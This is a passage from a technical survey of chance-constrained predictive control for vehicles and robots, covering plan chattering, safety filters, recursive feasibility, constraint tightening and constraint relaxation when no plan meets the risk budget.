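The band greatly reduces switching, but it keeps the vehicle off a permitted, lower-cost route most of the time. It also makes the controller less likely to choose a forbidden route. If route B's true risk were 1.1%, a controller with 1,000 runs and no band would choose it in 46% of cycles, compared with about 6% if it adopted the route only when the estimated risk was 0.5% or below.

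The designer could instead put the band above the budget, so that the controller adopts route B at 1% and drops it only above 1.5%. With 1,000 runs and a true risk of 0.9%, it would switch in only about 4% of cycles. But if the true risk were 1.1%, it would use a forbidden route in about 84% of cycles. This band makes decisions steadier by allowing violations of the constraint, so it suits only a designer who has set the budget below the acceptable risk.

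Another option is to add a penalty for switching to the objective. In Rawlings's example, the controller for a car with a manual gearbox penalizes the square of the change in gear at each step. Being 10% off the desired speed adds 0.2 per step and shifting by one gear adds 1, so a shift is worthwhile only if it avoids at least five such steps. The penalty discourages switching between permitted plans, but the controller must still drop a plan whose estimated risk has crossed a hard limit.

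### Reports from robot planners

Direct reports of chattering in chance-constrained planners are few. Several recent papers describe it in planners that score risk in other ways.

*FORTE* (Lee and Kim, 2026) describes a robot that moves among pedestrians and replans ten times a second. The robot predicts which areas people will occupy and gives each possible path a risk score. Lee and Kim note that always taking the path with the lowest score can make the robot switch repeatedly between ways around people. Their planner therefore keeps its previous path as long as that path's score stays at or below a fixed threshold. If the score rises above the threshold, the planner first looks for another path that passes people on the same sides, then considers the rest.

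The threshold limits a score rather than a probability, and Lee and Kim do not report how often the robot switched. Their rule stops working when every path scores above the threshold. The planner then picks the lowest-scoring path in each cycle, so the switching could return in the most crowded and dangerous situations.

*The Irrational Machine* (2025) uses the term "plan churn" for frequent changes to the start of a planned path when nothing relevant has changed in the world. It traces the problem to tiny drifts in learned costs and slow shifts in the weights on goals such as risk and time. The proposed controller accepts a new plan only if its cost is lower by a fixed amount, then follows the first few steps for a set time without reconsidering. It drops this commitment if the predicted risk of those steps exceeds a threshold, if a much better plan appears, or if it observes something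 new, such as a blocked path. The risk exception is sensible, but it reintroduces a cutoff, so the commitment can be interrupted repeatedly when the predicted risk hovers near the threshold.

*Adaptive Risk-Certified Event-Triggered Replanning for Dynamic Navigation* (2026) describes a planner that replans when the predicted risk over the planning horizon is high, instead of at fixed intervals. It performed better than a periodic planner that replanned almost as often, which the paper attributes to the timing of the replanning. Designers may therefore be able to reduce switching by replanning less often in safe conditions, while still being able to respond to danger.

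*Topology-Driven Parallel Trajectory Optimization in Dynamic Environments* (2024) is the closest report to the chance-constrained case. Its planner computes up to four paths at once, each passing the surrounding people in a different way. According to the paper, frequent switching between these ways can cause collisions, even if the robot always follows the path with the lowest cost at that moment. The planner therefore multiplies the cost of the previous choice by 0.75 before comparing it with the others, so it switches only if the old path's cost is more than 1.33 times that of the new one.

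A test varied this discount for a robot moving down a corridor with 12 pedestrians. With no preference for the previous choice, the planner more often failed to find any permitted path. When it kept the previous choice whenever possible, the robot took longer to arrive. A discount of 0.75 gave the fewest failures and still let the robot respond to real changes. In a laboratory trial, the robot switched sides smoothly when a pedestrian changed which side they meant to pass on.

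The discount test used a planner without a risk budget. A separate experiment added chance constraints that limited the probability of collision with each pedestrian at each time step to 10%, 1% or 0.1%. Over 200 runs at each level, the robot avoided collisions in 96%, 93% and 97% of runs, compared with 91%, 92% and 90% for a chance-constrained planner that computed only one path. The better results may come from having several paths available, from the preference for the previous choice, or both. The experiment did not separate these effects or count switches.

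### Chattering in safety filters

A safety filter monitors the main controller's commands and overrides unsafe ones. Some filters switch completely to a backup controller when the machine reaches the edge of its safe set, the states from which it can still avoid failure. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, explain that this switching interferes as little as possible in principle, but can cause chattering and erratic motion if the main controller keeps driving the machine toward the edge.

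The system can switch back and forth between plans even without measurement errors. Suppose the main controller moves a robot 10 cm toward a wall in each cycle, and the backup moves it 10 cm away whenever it reaches the edge of the safe set. The robot reaches the edge, backs away, and is then safe enough for the main controller to send it forward again. It changes direction in every cycle, and its changing position provides the varying input required for chattering.

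The usual alternative is to change the command only as much as safety requires. In this example, the robot would stop at the edge. Wang and colleagues describe filters that do this with a control barrier function, which measures how safe a state is and limits how quickly the robot may approach the edge. They state that these filters correct the command smoothly. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) takes a similar approach to reduce the jitter caused by hard switching. Its filter samples possible actions and, among those with a high enough safety score, picks the one nearest to the original command. If no sample scores high enough, the filter uses a standard action from its safety controller, so the command can still change suddenly.

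Small corrections do not prevent chattering when measurements are noisy. In tests in *The Space-Time Transform* (2026), two standard filters based on control barrier functions produced extreme chattering and kept the system safe in only 64% of runs. According to the paper, such chattering can wear out gearboxes, overheat parts and make a robot's structure vibrate. The paper proposes a filter that uses past measurements as well as the current one and gives much smoother control.

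Low chattering is a poor measure of safety on its own. In the same tests, smoothing the measurements before they reached the filter eliminated the chattering, but the safety rate fell to zero. The smoothing had removed the command from the safety condition, so the filter could no longer influence the system.

Probabilistic safety filters can combine hard switching with noisy estimates of risk. *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026) simulates many possible futures to find the latest time the robot can switch to a backup controller without exceeding a set risk tolerance. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) samples control sequences at every step. It accepts the main controller's command if at least one sequence leads to a safe future, and otherwise uses a backup command.

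The second design could chatter when few of the possible sequences are safe. If 1% are safe and the filter draws 100 new sequences each cycle, it finds a safe one 63% of the time, so two independent checks of the same command would disagree about 46% of the time. With 500 samples, the filter would find a safe sequence more than 99% of the time, and the checks would disagree only about 1% of the time.

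*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that control machines, recommends rules for returning control to the main controller without excessive switching. For example, a filter could switch to the backup as soon as the estimated risk exceeds 1% but return control only after the estimate has stayed below 0.5% for several cycles. This kind of hysteresis never delays the protective action, so its main drawback is that the backup stays in control longer than necessary.

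## Recursive feasibility and constraint tightening

A disturbance that pushes the current plan over the risk budget may leave no other plan to replace it. Recursive feasibility is the property that rules this out: if a permitted plan exists now, one will exist at every later replanning step. Lorenzen and colleagues define it one step at a time. If D(x) is the feasible set from state x, then for every disturbance that can occur,

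D(current state) is not empty ⇒ D(next state) is not empty

If this holds at every step, the controller never runs out of permitted plans.

### How one gust can remove every plan

Suppose a vehicle travels beside a marked line. Crossing the line is a violation but not a crash, and the risk budget allows a 1% probability of being over the line at each step. At each step, the vehicle can move up to 10 cm sideways, and gusts push it sideways by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 10 cm. The vehicle is now 30 cm from the line. Staying close to the line saves effort, so the controller plans to move 6 cm toward it and then 10 cm away in each later step.

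| Steps ahead | Planned distance | Distance needed for a 1% risk | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 cm | 23.3 cm | 0.8% |
| 2 | 34 cm | 32.9 cm | 0.8% |
| 3 | 44 cm | 40.3 cm | 0.6% |

The plan meets the budget at every step. The vehicle makes its first move, and a gust pushes it 15 cm toward the line, leaving it 9 cm away. Its safest next move is 10 cm away from the line, to a planned distance of 19 cm. That is 1.9 standard deviations, so the risk is 2.9%. Even this move exceeds the budget, so the feasible set is empty.

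The vehicle has not crossed the line, but no plan from its current position meets the budget. Any gust that pushed it more than 10.7 cm toward the line would have had this effect, and about 14% of gusts are that strong. The budget limits the probability of crossing the line to 1%, but it does not limit the probability of reaching such a position.

### Bounded and unbounded disturbances

In this example, a guarantee is possible only if the vehicle can move at least as far in one step as the largest gust can push it. It can then undo any gust and return to its planned distance. If the largest gust can push the vehicle even 1 cm farther than it can move in one step, a long enough run of such gusts will carry it to a position with no permitted plan, wherever it starts. A vehicle with momentum needs several steps to turn around, so it has to keep more room in reserve.

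Gaussian gusts have no largest value. If the vehicle plans to be 63 cm from the line, it loses its last permitted plan only when the next gust exceeds 50 cm, which happens about once in 3.5 million steps, or once every four days at ten steps a second. Planning to stay farther away makes this rarer but can't rule it out, because each new plan has to start from the measured position and a gust can put the vehicle anywhere. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic MPC under Disturbance-Affine Feedback Policies* describes recursive feasibility as generally unattainable for such disturbances. It adds that bounded disturbances are not enough on their own, since a chance constraint covers only most of the possible outcomes, so the designer has to add further constraints.

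Disturbances that fade are a partial exception. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) shows that a controller can keep the total probability of ever violating a constraint within a budget, even under unbounded disturbances, if, for example, their variance shrinks fast enough. This result does not help with disturbances that persist, such as steady wind acting on a vehicle.

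### Tightening for bounded disturbances

Constraint tightening means planning with a stricter limit than the real one. The stricter sample limits described earlier allow for errors in the estimated risk. Here the margin allows for disturbances that will occur before the controller plans again.

Lorenzen and colleagues study linear systems with independent, bounded disturbances. They split the predicted state into a nominal part, which is the path without disturbances, and an error part, which a fixed feedback rule keeps small. They then tighten three sets of limits on the nominal path:

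- Each state limit moves inward by the appropriate quantile of the error at that step, as in the table above.
- The limits on later control inputs also move inward, so that the planned input plus the feedback correction stays within its real limit with high probability. The input that the controller actually applies always respects the real limit.
- The nominal path must end in a set from which the feedback rule alone can keep meeting the constraints.

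These changes do not guarantee recursive feasibility, because each new disturbance still changes the risk of the old plan.

The older remedy treats only the last disturbance before each predicted step as random and sets all earlier ones to their worst-case values. Suppose the gusts still have a standard deviation of 10 cm but never exceed 40 cm, and the vehicle can move up to 50 cm per step. Its feedback rule removes half of any deviation at each step. This gives the following margins from the line.

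| Steps ahead | Chance constraint only | Last gust random, earlier ones worst | All gusts worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 cm | 23 cm | 40 cm |
| 2 | 26 cm | 43 cm | 60 cm |
| 3 | 27 cm | 53 cm | 70 cm |
| 4 | 27 cm | 58 cm | 75 cm |

With the margins in the middle column, the old plan still satisfies the constraints after any gust. If the vehicle planned to be 43 cm away in two steps and the largest gust hits it in the first step, the feedback rule removes half of the resulting 40 cm deviation. The planned distance falls to 23 cm, the minimum the constraint requires one step ahead. With the margins in the first column, the planned distance would have been 26 cm, and a gust of 5.5 cm would have been enough to make the old plan violate the constraint.

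The drawback is a much larger margin. Köhler, Geuss and Zeilinger (2023) identify extreme cases in *On stochastic MPC formulations with closed-loop guarantees*. If a disturbance changes a vehicle's speed first and its position only one step later, the position one step ahead is certain. The last disturbance then adds nothing to the margin and all the others count at their worst-case values, so a 20% budget and a 0.01% budget give the same plan. The margin also depends on the largest disturbance assumed, even if disturbances of that size almost never occur. Raising the bound on the gusts from 40 cm to 80 cm would leave the first column almost unchanged, but the middle column would level off at 103 cm instead of 63 cm, even though gusts of more than 40 cm toward the line would occur only about once in 30,000 steps.

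Lorenzen and colleagues avoid much of this caution by distinguishing between requiring the old plan to remain permitted at the next step and requiring only that some permitted plan exist. Recursive feasibility needs only the second, so they keep the milder margins and add a constraint on the first step. Before the system starts operating, a computer finds all the states from which the tightened problem has a solution, then repeatedly removes those from which no permitted first input would keep the system inside the set under every possible disturbance. While the system runs, the controller must choose a first input that keeps the next state in the remaining set under every possible disturbance.

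In the example with 40 cm gusts, this constraint has no effect. The vehicle can move 50 cm per step, so it can always get back to 23 cm from the line and never needs the larger margins in the middle column. In other systems, the first-step constraint shrinks the set of states where the controller works, but that set is still larger than it would be with worst-case margins at every later step.

Lorenzen and colleagues measured the difference on a linear model of a voltage converter with two state variables. The controller planned eight steps ahead and could break each of four state limits with a probability of up to 20%. The region of starting states with a permitted plan was 1.7 times as large as with the older mixed margins and 3.4 times as large as with a controller that assumed the worst case throughout. In a separate test with one such limit, 10,000 simulated runs broke it an average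 of 20% of the time over the first six steps, the full amount allowed. An earlier method based on a confidence region for the errors had broken it 14.4% of the time. A 20% allowance is loose, and the advantage over worst-case planning shrinks as the allowance approaches zero.

A larger feasible region can come with slower convergence. The usual proof that the controller makes progress at every step requires the previous plan to remain feasible. Lorenzen and colleagues let the designer cap the probability that the previous plan becomes infeasible. A cap of zero gives the older mixed margins, and a looser cap enlarges the feasible region but weakens the guaranteed bound on average cost.

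The guarantee also depends on the assumed bound. If a gust is larger than the designer allowed for, the controller may still have no permitted plan.

### Moving obstacles

The disturbance can also be a change in the controller's predictions about other vehicles. *Probabilistic Recursively Feasible Motion Planning Under Uncertain Environments* (Sung, Ham and colleagues, 2026) studies a car that changes lanes near another car. At each planning step τ, the controller predicts where the other car will be at each later time t and computes a safe set S(t | τ), which contains the positions far enough from the other car to meet the risk budget for time t.

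Their lemma states that the controller is recursively feasible if

S(t | τ) ⊆ S(t | τ+1)

for every planning step and every later time. The proof is short. If the current plan puts the car at a safe position at time t, and every position that is safe now will still be safe after the next prediction, then the rest of the current plan is still permitted. The same argument applies at each later step.

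New predictions break this condition because they move the safe set as well as enlarging it. When the controller observes the other car again, it becomes less uncertain about that car's future position, so the required distance shrinks. But the center of the prediction also moves, perhaps toward the controller's own car. In the simulation by Sung and colleagues, the other car's motion along the road varies randomly around its average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m per step. For a position nine steps ahead, one new observation shortens the required distance by only 0.22 m, and the predicted center moves toward the controller's car by more than that about a third of the time.

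An earlier method by some of the same researchers assumed that the reduction in uncertainty would always outweigh the movement of the center. Sung and colleagues found that this assumption held in none of their nine-step simulations, even with a perfect predictor.

They instead add a margin. Let σ be the standard deviation of the other car's position at time t as predicted now, and σ′ the value after the next observation. Let s be the standard deviation of the change in the predicted center. The margin follows in three steps:

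1. The required distance from the predicted center is now r + z(1 − ε_t)·σ, where r is the minimum distance between the cars and ε_t is the share of the risk budget for time t. After the next observation it will be r + z(1 − ε_t)·σ′.
2. With an added margin c, a position at the edge of the current safe set stays safe if the center moves toward it by no more than c + z(1 − ε_t)·(σ − σ′).
3. The movement of the center is normally distributed with mean zero, so it stays below z(1 − γ̄)·s with probability 1 − γ̄, where γ̄ is the accepted chance that the condition fails for this pair of t and τ.

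The smallest sufficient margin is therefore

c = max(0, z(1 − γ̄)·s − z(1 − ε_t)·(σ − σ′))

The controller adds one such margin for each new prediction it will receive before the last step leading to time t. In the lane-change test, the total risk budget was 5% over nine steps, so ε_t was 0.56%. Sung and colleagues accepted a 10% chance of losing feasibility and divided it among 36 pairs of times and planning steps, so γ̄ was 0.28%. The next table gives the margins when the other car is directly ahead or behind. These are added to the minimum distance of 4 m.

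| Steps ahead | Margin for the risk budget | Added margin for new predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 m | 0 m |
| 2 | 1.8 m | 0.9 m |
| 5 | 2.8 m | 4.0 m |
| 9 | 3.8 m | 8.6 m |

At the start of the lane change, the added margin for the final position is more than twice the margin for the risk budget. The added margin shrinks during the maneuver because fewer new predictions remain.

Sung and colleagues ran 1,000 trials, with a new plan every half second, and compared their controller with one that used only the ordinary chance constraint.

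| | Ordinary controller | With added margin |
|---|---|---|
| Trials that stayed feasible | 88.2% | 99.2% |
| Deviation from the reference path (cost) | 25.15 | 69.38 |
| Minimum distance from the other car | 4.74 m | 4.95 m |
| Computing time | 0.034 s | 0.034 s |

The number of trials that lost feasibility fell from 118 to 8, but the cost measure rose to 2.8 times its former value. The chance of losing feasibility is now below 1%, far less than the 10% the designers were willing to accept. Much of this extra safety probably comes from adding the margins one by one, which protects against a large move toward the car at every new prediction, although eight such moves in a row are extremely unlikely.

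The guarantee assumes a predictor whose forecasts follow the true distribution of the other car's movements and are consistent over time. Consistency means that the forecast it makes now for a car that passes through a given point matches the forecast it will make later if the car reaches that point. Sung and colleagues acknowledge that existing predictors do not fully have these properties, and they leave the effect of approximations to future work. Their simulation avoided the problem by drawing the other car's speed from a known normal distribution at every step. Real drivers also react to a car merging in front of them. The proof covers a single maneuver with a fixed end, so it does not extend to continuous driving.

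Other planners for moving obstacles depend on similar assumptions. The proof in *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) requires the time between updates to other vehicles' predicted reach to be longer than the planning horizon. Sung and colleagues object that such a planner can suddenly lose feasibility when an update arrives. For obstacles that the robot cannot yet see, *OcclusionCBF* (2026) guarantees feasibility between updates. The set of recoverable states can change abruptly at an update, so the full guarantee requires a further condition to hold at each one.

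### Gaussian disturbances and the choice of starting state

Controllers for Gaussian disturbances can relax the constraint or switch to a backup plan when no permitted plan exists. Some avoid the problem by changing the state from which they calculate the risk.

In indirect feedback, the controller applies its constraints to an imaginary vehicle that follows the nominal path. The real vehicle steers toward that path, and its measured position affects only the objective function. Because gusts don't move the imaginary vehicle, its previous plan always remains feasible. *Distributionally Robust Indirect-Feedback Stochastic MPC with Gelbrich Ambiguity Sets* (2026) uses this argument to prove recursive feasibility for every disturbance, and extends the constraint guarantee to a set of possible distributions. The extension requires disturbances to be independent over time, which excludes wind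 that stays strong for several steps.

The controller in *Stochastic MPC with Online-optimized Policies and Closed-loop Guarantees* (Bartos, Didier and colleagues, 2025) starts each plan from the measured state and optimizes its feedback rule at every step instead of fixing it in advance. After each disturbance, it recalculates the old plan's risk at each future step and uses these values as the new risk limits. The old plan meets these limits by definition, so a permitted plan always exists.

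After the 15 cm gust, the old plan for the vehicle beside the line has a 2.9% risk at the next step and a 2.0% risk at the one after, so the controller uses those figures as its limits instead of 1%. If the gust had pushed the vehicle 15 cm away from the line, the old plan's risk at the next step would have been about one in two million, and the new plan would have to be at least that safe. The original budget still holds on average because the controller may not use a favorable gust to take more risk later.

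The guarantee is therefore conditioned on the initial state x₀, the one the controller measured before it made its first plan:

Pr(violation at step k | x₀) ≤ ε for every step k

It does not limit the probability of a violation given the vehicle's current state. The same objection applied to mixed strategies, which meet the budget only for someone who does not know how the coin landed. Here an observer who sees the vehicle 9 cm from the line knows that its risk at the next step is 2.9%. If the old plan would certainly break a constraint at the next step, the new limit for that step is 100%, so the constraint has no effect there.

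Bartos and colleagues tested the method on a simulated heating system that had to keep a room above 21°C with at least 70% probability at each step. Over 5,000 runs of ten steps, the lowest share of runs above the limit at any step was 69.4%, which is within sampling error of 70%. An earlier method kept the room above the limit in at least 91.2% of runs at each step, so it used much less of the permitted 30% risk. The new method's cost was only slightly lower, at −18.86 compared with −18.72. A policy that the controller computed once and never revised had a cost of −18.85, so replanning brought almost no benefit. A variant with a less restrictive condition on the end of each plan did better, with a cost of −19.65.

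The same test showed that feedback optimized online does not combine easily with indirect feedback. The proof for indirect feedback requires the real vehicle's deviations to evolve independently of the optimization, which they no longer do when the controller keeps changing its feedback rule. When the two were combined, every run violated the temperature limit at one of the steps. The method by Bartos and colleagues avoids this failure, but it applies to linear systems. It also cannot enforce hard limits on the control inputs, such as the maximum output of a heater or motor, because a Gaussian disturbance can require a correction of any size.

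A guarantee can also be conditioned on a state more recent than the initial one. Knaup and Tsiotras (2024), in *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Time-Varying Linear Systems*, describe two versions of a controller for systems that change over time, such as a car whose response to steering depends on its speed. One version always continues from the distribution it predicted earlier, and its guarantee is conditioned on the initial state. The other starts from the measured state whenever a permitted plan exists from there and otherwise falls back on the earlier prediction. Its guarantee is conditioned on the most recent measured state that had a permitted plan. *Stochastic Data-driven Predictive Control of Linear Systems with Sub-Gaussian Disturbances* (2026) gives the same kind of guarantee.

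In 20 simulated drives, Knaup and Tsiotras's controller always had a permitted plan. The planner failed in 3 drives when they removed the condition on where each plan must end, and in 6 when they computed that condition for the average speed and road curvature instead of their full range. With so few drives, the difference between 3 and 6 could be due to chance.

For bounded disturbances, Köhler and colleagues' controller conditions the constraint on a state up to M steps in the past, where the designer chooses M. With M = 1 it uses the older mixed margins, and with M unlimited it becomes indirect feedback. A small M keeps the risk limit close to the vehicle's present situation but requires more worst-case caution. Increasing M allows plans with a lower objective value, but the limit may then depend on a situation the vehicle left long ago.

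## Acting when no plan meets the budget

A controller that finds no permitted plan must still send a command in the next cycle. In the last section's example, a gust left the vehicle 9 cm from the marked line instead of the planned 24 cm. Suppose a wall stands 20 cm beyond the line. The safest move takes the vehicle 10 cm farther from the line, to 19 cm, which is short of the required 23.3 cm and leaves a 2.9% risk of crossing the line.

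Constraint tightening makes it rarer that no plan meets the budget, but can't rule it out when gusts are Gaussian. Knaup and Tsiotras observe that earlier proofs of recursive feasibility under unbounded disturbances all relaxed either the state from which the controller plans or the safety constraints. The controller can also hand control to a backup.

### Planning from the predicted state

Hewing, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Indirect Feedback*, keep the budget and change the starting point of the plan. Their controller works as follows:

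1. It splits the vehicle's position x into a nominal position z and an error e = x − z. At the start of the run, z equals the measured position.
2. Its command is v + K·e, where v is the planned move of the nominal position and K is a fixed feedback gain that corrects part of the error.
3. In the next cycle it measures x again, but it starts the new nominal plan from the position that the old plan predicted.
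4. It applies the constraints, with a margin for error, to the nominal path, and minimizes the expected cost from the measured position.

If the feedback removes half of each deviation, the error follows

next error = ½·(current error) + gust

This equation does not include the optimizer's choices, so the designer can compute the spread of the error at every future step before the run begins. For a 1% budget, the nominal path must stay 23.3 cm from the line at the first step, 26.0 cm at the second and up to 26.9 cm later.

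After the gust, the nominal position is still 24 cm from the line and the error is −15 cm. Suppose the objective favors staying close to the line. The nominal position then moves 2 cm away, to the required 26 cm, and the feedback adds 7.5 cm. The vehicle moves 9.5 cm and aims for 18.5 cm, where its risk is 3.2%. It could have moved 10 cm and cut the risk to 2.9%, but no constraint required the larger move.

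The 1% limit applies to the risk calculated from the state at the start of the run alone, as in the method by Bartos and colleagues. The risk at the second step is 1% when averaged over all possible first gusts, but it is about 0.5% after a calm first step and 3.2% after a 15 cm gust. The guarantee also assumes that the vehicle can always make the correction. A gust of more than 16 cm toward the line would require a move longer than 10 cm, and Hewing and colleagues acknowledge that hard limits on the controls generally require bounded disturbances.

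They tested indirect feedback on a simulated vehicle that had to keep its speed within a limit with at least 80% probability at each step. In 1,000 runs, the highest violation rate at any step was 8.0% and the average cost was 7.76. A controller that planned from the measured state whenever it could had similar results, 6.9% and 7.71. The difference was much larger when the real actuator was only a fifth as strong as in the model. Indirect feedback broke the limit in up to 19.8% of runs, compared with 11.0% for the other controller, although its cost was lower (91 against 146). When the model is wrong, the predicted state is inaccurate, and nothing in the constraints corrects it.

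Köhler and Zeilinger (2022), in *Recursively feasible stochastic predictive control using an interpolating initial state constraint*, let the optimizer start from any blend of the measured and predicted states. Earlier controllers had to pick one or the other, which can split the permitted commands into separate ranges. In their inventory example, suppose the stock is 2 units above its predicted level. Planning from the prediction permits adjustments from −1.25 to −0.75, and planning from the measurement permits −0.25 to 0.25. An either-or controller's command can jump between these ranges, but blending also permits the adjustments between them. In their simulation, blending reduced the cost only slightly, to 82.0% of that of plain linear feedback, compared with 82.3% for the either-or choice and 83.0% for indirect feedback. An older rule that restarted from the measured state whenever possible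 had a cost of 153%.

Köhler and Zeilinger also find a gap in the usual proof for either-or controllers. That proof relies on a plan made from a measured state meeting the budget at every later step until the controller next restarts from a measurement. But if the controller has not restarted since step 5, for example, the gusts since then must have been bad enough to prevent a restart, so the risk calculated at step 5 is too low. Their own proof avoids the gap by requiring symmetric error margins and a disturbance distribution with a single central peak.

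### The flat-tire objection

Fiacchini, Mammarella and Dabbene (2025), in *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires*, reject the whole approach. They argue that a driver may have had a very low chance of a puncture when the trip began, but once a tire is flat, that earlier probability is useless and the driver has to fix the tire. Similarly, when the vehicle is known to be 9 cm from the line, the controller should not plan as if it were 24 cm away.

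They add that indirect feedback is inconsistent. It needs a permitted plan from the measured state at the start, so it would not begin a run 9 cm from the line, yet it allows that position one step later. The earlier version of their paper, Fiacchini, Mammarella and Dabbene (2024), *Measured-state conditioned recursive feasibility for stochastic model predictive control*, makes the same point but grants that the initial guarantee is very important in practice, because the controller always has a problem it can solve.

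The best defense of indirect feedback is that it preserves the initial guarantee over the whole run, while planning from the measured state can lose it. Suppose a controller uses the full 1% budget whenever the measured position allows and otherwise makes the safest move. After a first plan that aims for 24 cm, its average risk at the second step is about 1.6%. Bad gusts push the risk above 1%, and good gusts never bring it below 1% because the controller uses the extra room to move closer to the line. Indirect feedback keeps the average at 1%. As with mixed strategies, that average matters more to a fleet operator than to a passenger in the vehicle that is 9 cm from the line.

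*Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Initial State and Variance Interpolation* (2023) defends blending on different grounds, arguing that the measured state is not necessarily the best one to plan from. It compares blending to a Kalman filter, which combines a prediction with a measurement. The comparison is weak when the measurement is accurate, because a Kalman filter discounts a measurement only to the extent that it is noisy.

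### Relaxing the limits as little as possible

Fiacchini and colleagues always plan from the measured state and stretch the limits when necessary. They multiply the permitted range of states by a factor γₓ and the permitted range of controls by γᵤ, both at least 1, and the controller minimizes

cost + η·max(γₓ − 1, γᵤ − 1)

where η is a large weight. The nominal state z planned ℓ steps ahead must satisfy

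size of z ≤ γₓ·r − ρ(1 − λ^ℓ)

Here r is the size of the permitted range, measured as a weighted distance from the target, so the range is an ellipsoid. The margin for error, ρ(1 − λ^ℓ), grows toward ρ as the number of steps ℓ increases. The number λ is between 0 and 1, and is larger when the feedback removes deviations more slowly.

Suppose the vehicle's target is the middle of a corridor, 100 cm from the line. The safest move falls 4.3 cm short of the required distance, so γₓ must be 1.043. The controller plans as if the line were 4.3 cm closer to the wall, and the vehicle moves the full 10 cm. The risk of crossing the real line is 2.9%.

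The stretched limit still leaves 15.7 cm in front of the wall. If the original limit were the wall itself, a limit 4.3 cm inside it would have no physical meaning, and the operator would need to know the probability of a collision. Fiacchini and colleagues show how to turn a relaxed plan into a bound on the probability of violating the original limit, as long as the planned state is inside that limit. They also note that the controller could relax the probability directly.

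Their proof that the need for relaxation fades compares each new problem with the previous plan:

1. Drop the first step of the old plan and add the effect of the latest gust to the rest. The feedback shrinks that effect by a factor of at least λ at each step.
2. Every remaining point is now one step closer, so its margin for error falls from ρ(1 − λ^(ℓ+1)) to ρ(1 − λ^ℓ).
3. If ρ is at least √(n(1 − λ)/(1 + λ)), where n is the number of state variables, this reduction offsets the gust on average, and the expected γ does not rise.
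4. The expected total of cost and penalty then falls until the state is close to the target, where the limits need no stretching. This step requires further conditions on the size of the disturbances relative to the limits.

According to the theorem, the expected value of γ converges to 1. For Gaussian gusts this can be only approximately true, because γ is never below 1 and a strong enough gust can always push it above 1. From the vehicle's present position, the expected shortfall drops from 4.3 cm now to 1.8 cm at the next step. But a vehicle that aims for 24 cm and has no shortfall now has an expected shortfall of 0.7 cm at the next step. If the objective draws the vehicle to the middle of the corridor, as the theorem assumes, gusts that require relaxation become very rare.

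Fiacchini and colleagues compared their controller with one that plans from the measured state when it can and from the predicted state otherwise. The second controller uses the same idea as indirect feedback but is a different method. They tested both controllers on a simple system with a position and a speed, in 1,000 runs of ten steps from each starting state.

| Starting state (position, speed) | Mean cost with relaxation | Mean cost with the rival |
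|---|---|---|
| (−30, 0), far from the edge of feasibility | 2,951 | 2,956 |
| (−40, 37), close to the edge | 8,584 | 11,085 |

The methods were practically identical far from the edge, but relaxation had a 23% lower cost near it. The cost measure does not count violations, so the comparison does not show how much of the saving came from exceeding the limits.

Neither controller limited the first control input in this test, but a motor can't exceed its maximum output however large γᵤ is. Starting from (−40, 40), where the rival controller had no permitted plan, the relaxed controller had a mean cost of 9,999 with no limit on the first input and 15,460 with a hard limit. The hard limit also invalidates the proof of recursive feasibility, because a plan may include an excessive input at the next step, which the limit forbids when that step arrives.

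### Restoring feasibility first

The weight η must be large enough that avoiding relaxation takes priority over reducing cost. Deori, Garatti and Prandini, in *A randomized relaxation method to ensure feasibility in stochastic control*, avoid choosing this weight by solving two problems in turn. The first is to find the smallest allowances h, regardless of cost, that must be added to the state limits for some plan to meet the probability requirement. The second is to find the lowest-cost plan with those allowances fixed. If the original problem has a permitted plan, every allowance is zero and the limits are unchanged.

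Each time step can have its own allowance. For the vehicle, solving the first problem gives an allowance of 4.3 cm for the next step and zero afterward, because the vehicle can reach 29 cm in two steps by moving away at full speed, and only 26 cm is required. A single γ would have loosened the limits at every step.

Deori and colleagues replace the probability requirement with random samples, as in the scenario approach. They tested the method on four masses connected by springs, where the controller had to keep every spring's deformation within 3 units for five seconds with 95% probability. No plan satisfied the original limits on all 2,447 samples. The table compares the two-stage method with a single problem that minimizes cost + μ·(sum of the squared allowances).

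| Method | Cost | Largest allowance | Probability of breaking the original limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages | 56.0 | 0.53 | 5.5% |
| μ = 100 | 51.1 | 0.53 | 7.8% |
| μ = 10 | 17.0 | 1.01 | 7.9% |
| μ = 1 | 4.9 | 1.57 | 13.3% |
| μ = 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.47 | 44.2% |

With a very large μ, the solver practically ignored cost and returned a plan with a cost of 526. The two-stage method avoids this numerical problem and came closest to the 5% budget. But it accepts any increase in cost to reduce the allowances even slightly. Here its plan cost more than three times as much as the plan for μ = 10 and lowered the probability of a violation by 2.4 percentage points. If the controller has to exceed the budget anyway, a designer willing to accept a higher probability of violation for a lower cost might well prefer μ = 10.

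### Soft constraints and exact penalties

A soft constraint is one that the controller may violate by accepting a penalty in its objective. The penalty is exact if it leaves the best plan unchanged whenever the controller can meet the constraint, so the controller violates the constraint only when it cannot avoid doing so.

Suppose a permitted plan exists and each centimeter closer to the line reduces the cost by 3 units. A penalty of 5 units per centimeter of violation is exact, because violating the limit by 1 cm would save 3 units but add a penalty of 5. A penalty of 2 units per centimeter is too small, and the controller would violate the limit without needing to. A squared penalty is not exact at any weight. At a weight of 1, a violation of s centimeters saves 3s and adds a penalty of s², so the controller chooses a violation of 1.5 cm. A larger weight shrinks this violation but never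 eliminates it, because the penalty for a small enough violation is always less than the saving.

The constraint's Lagrange multiplier measures how much the objective improves per unit of violation. According to *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (2025), a linear penalty is exact only if its weight is at least as large as this multiplier. The multiplier changes with the state, so a fixed weight must cover its largest possible value. *Receding-horizon Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Hard Input Constraints* (2015) points out that finding this value is itself a nonconvex problem. *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* warns that a large linear term can be detrimental, so simply choosing a huge weight is not safe.

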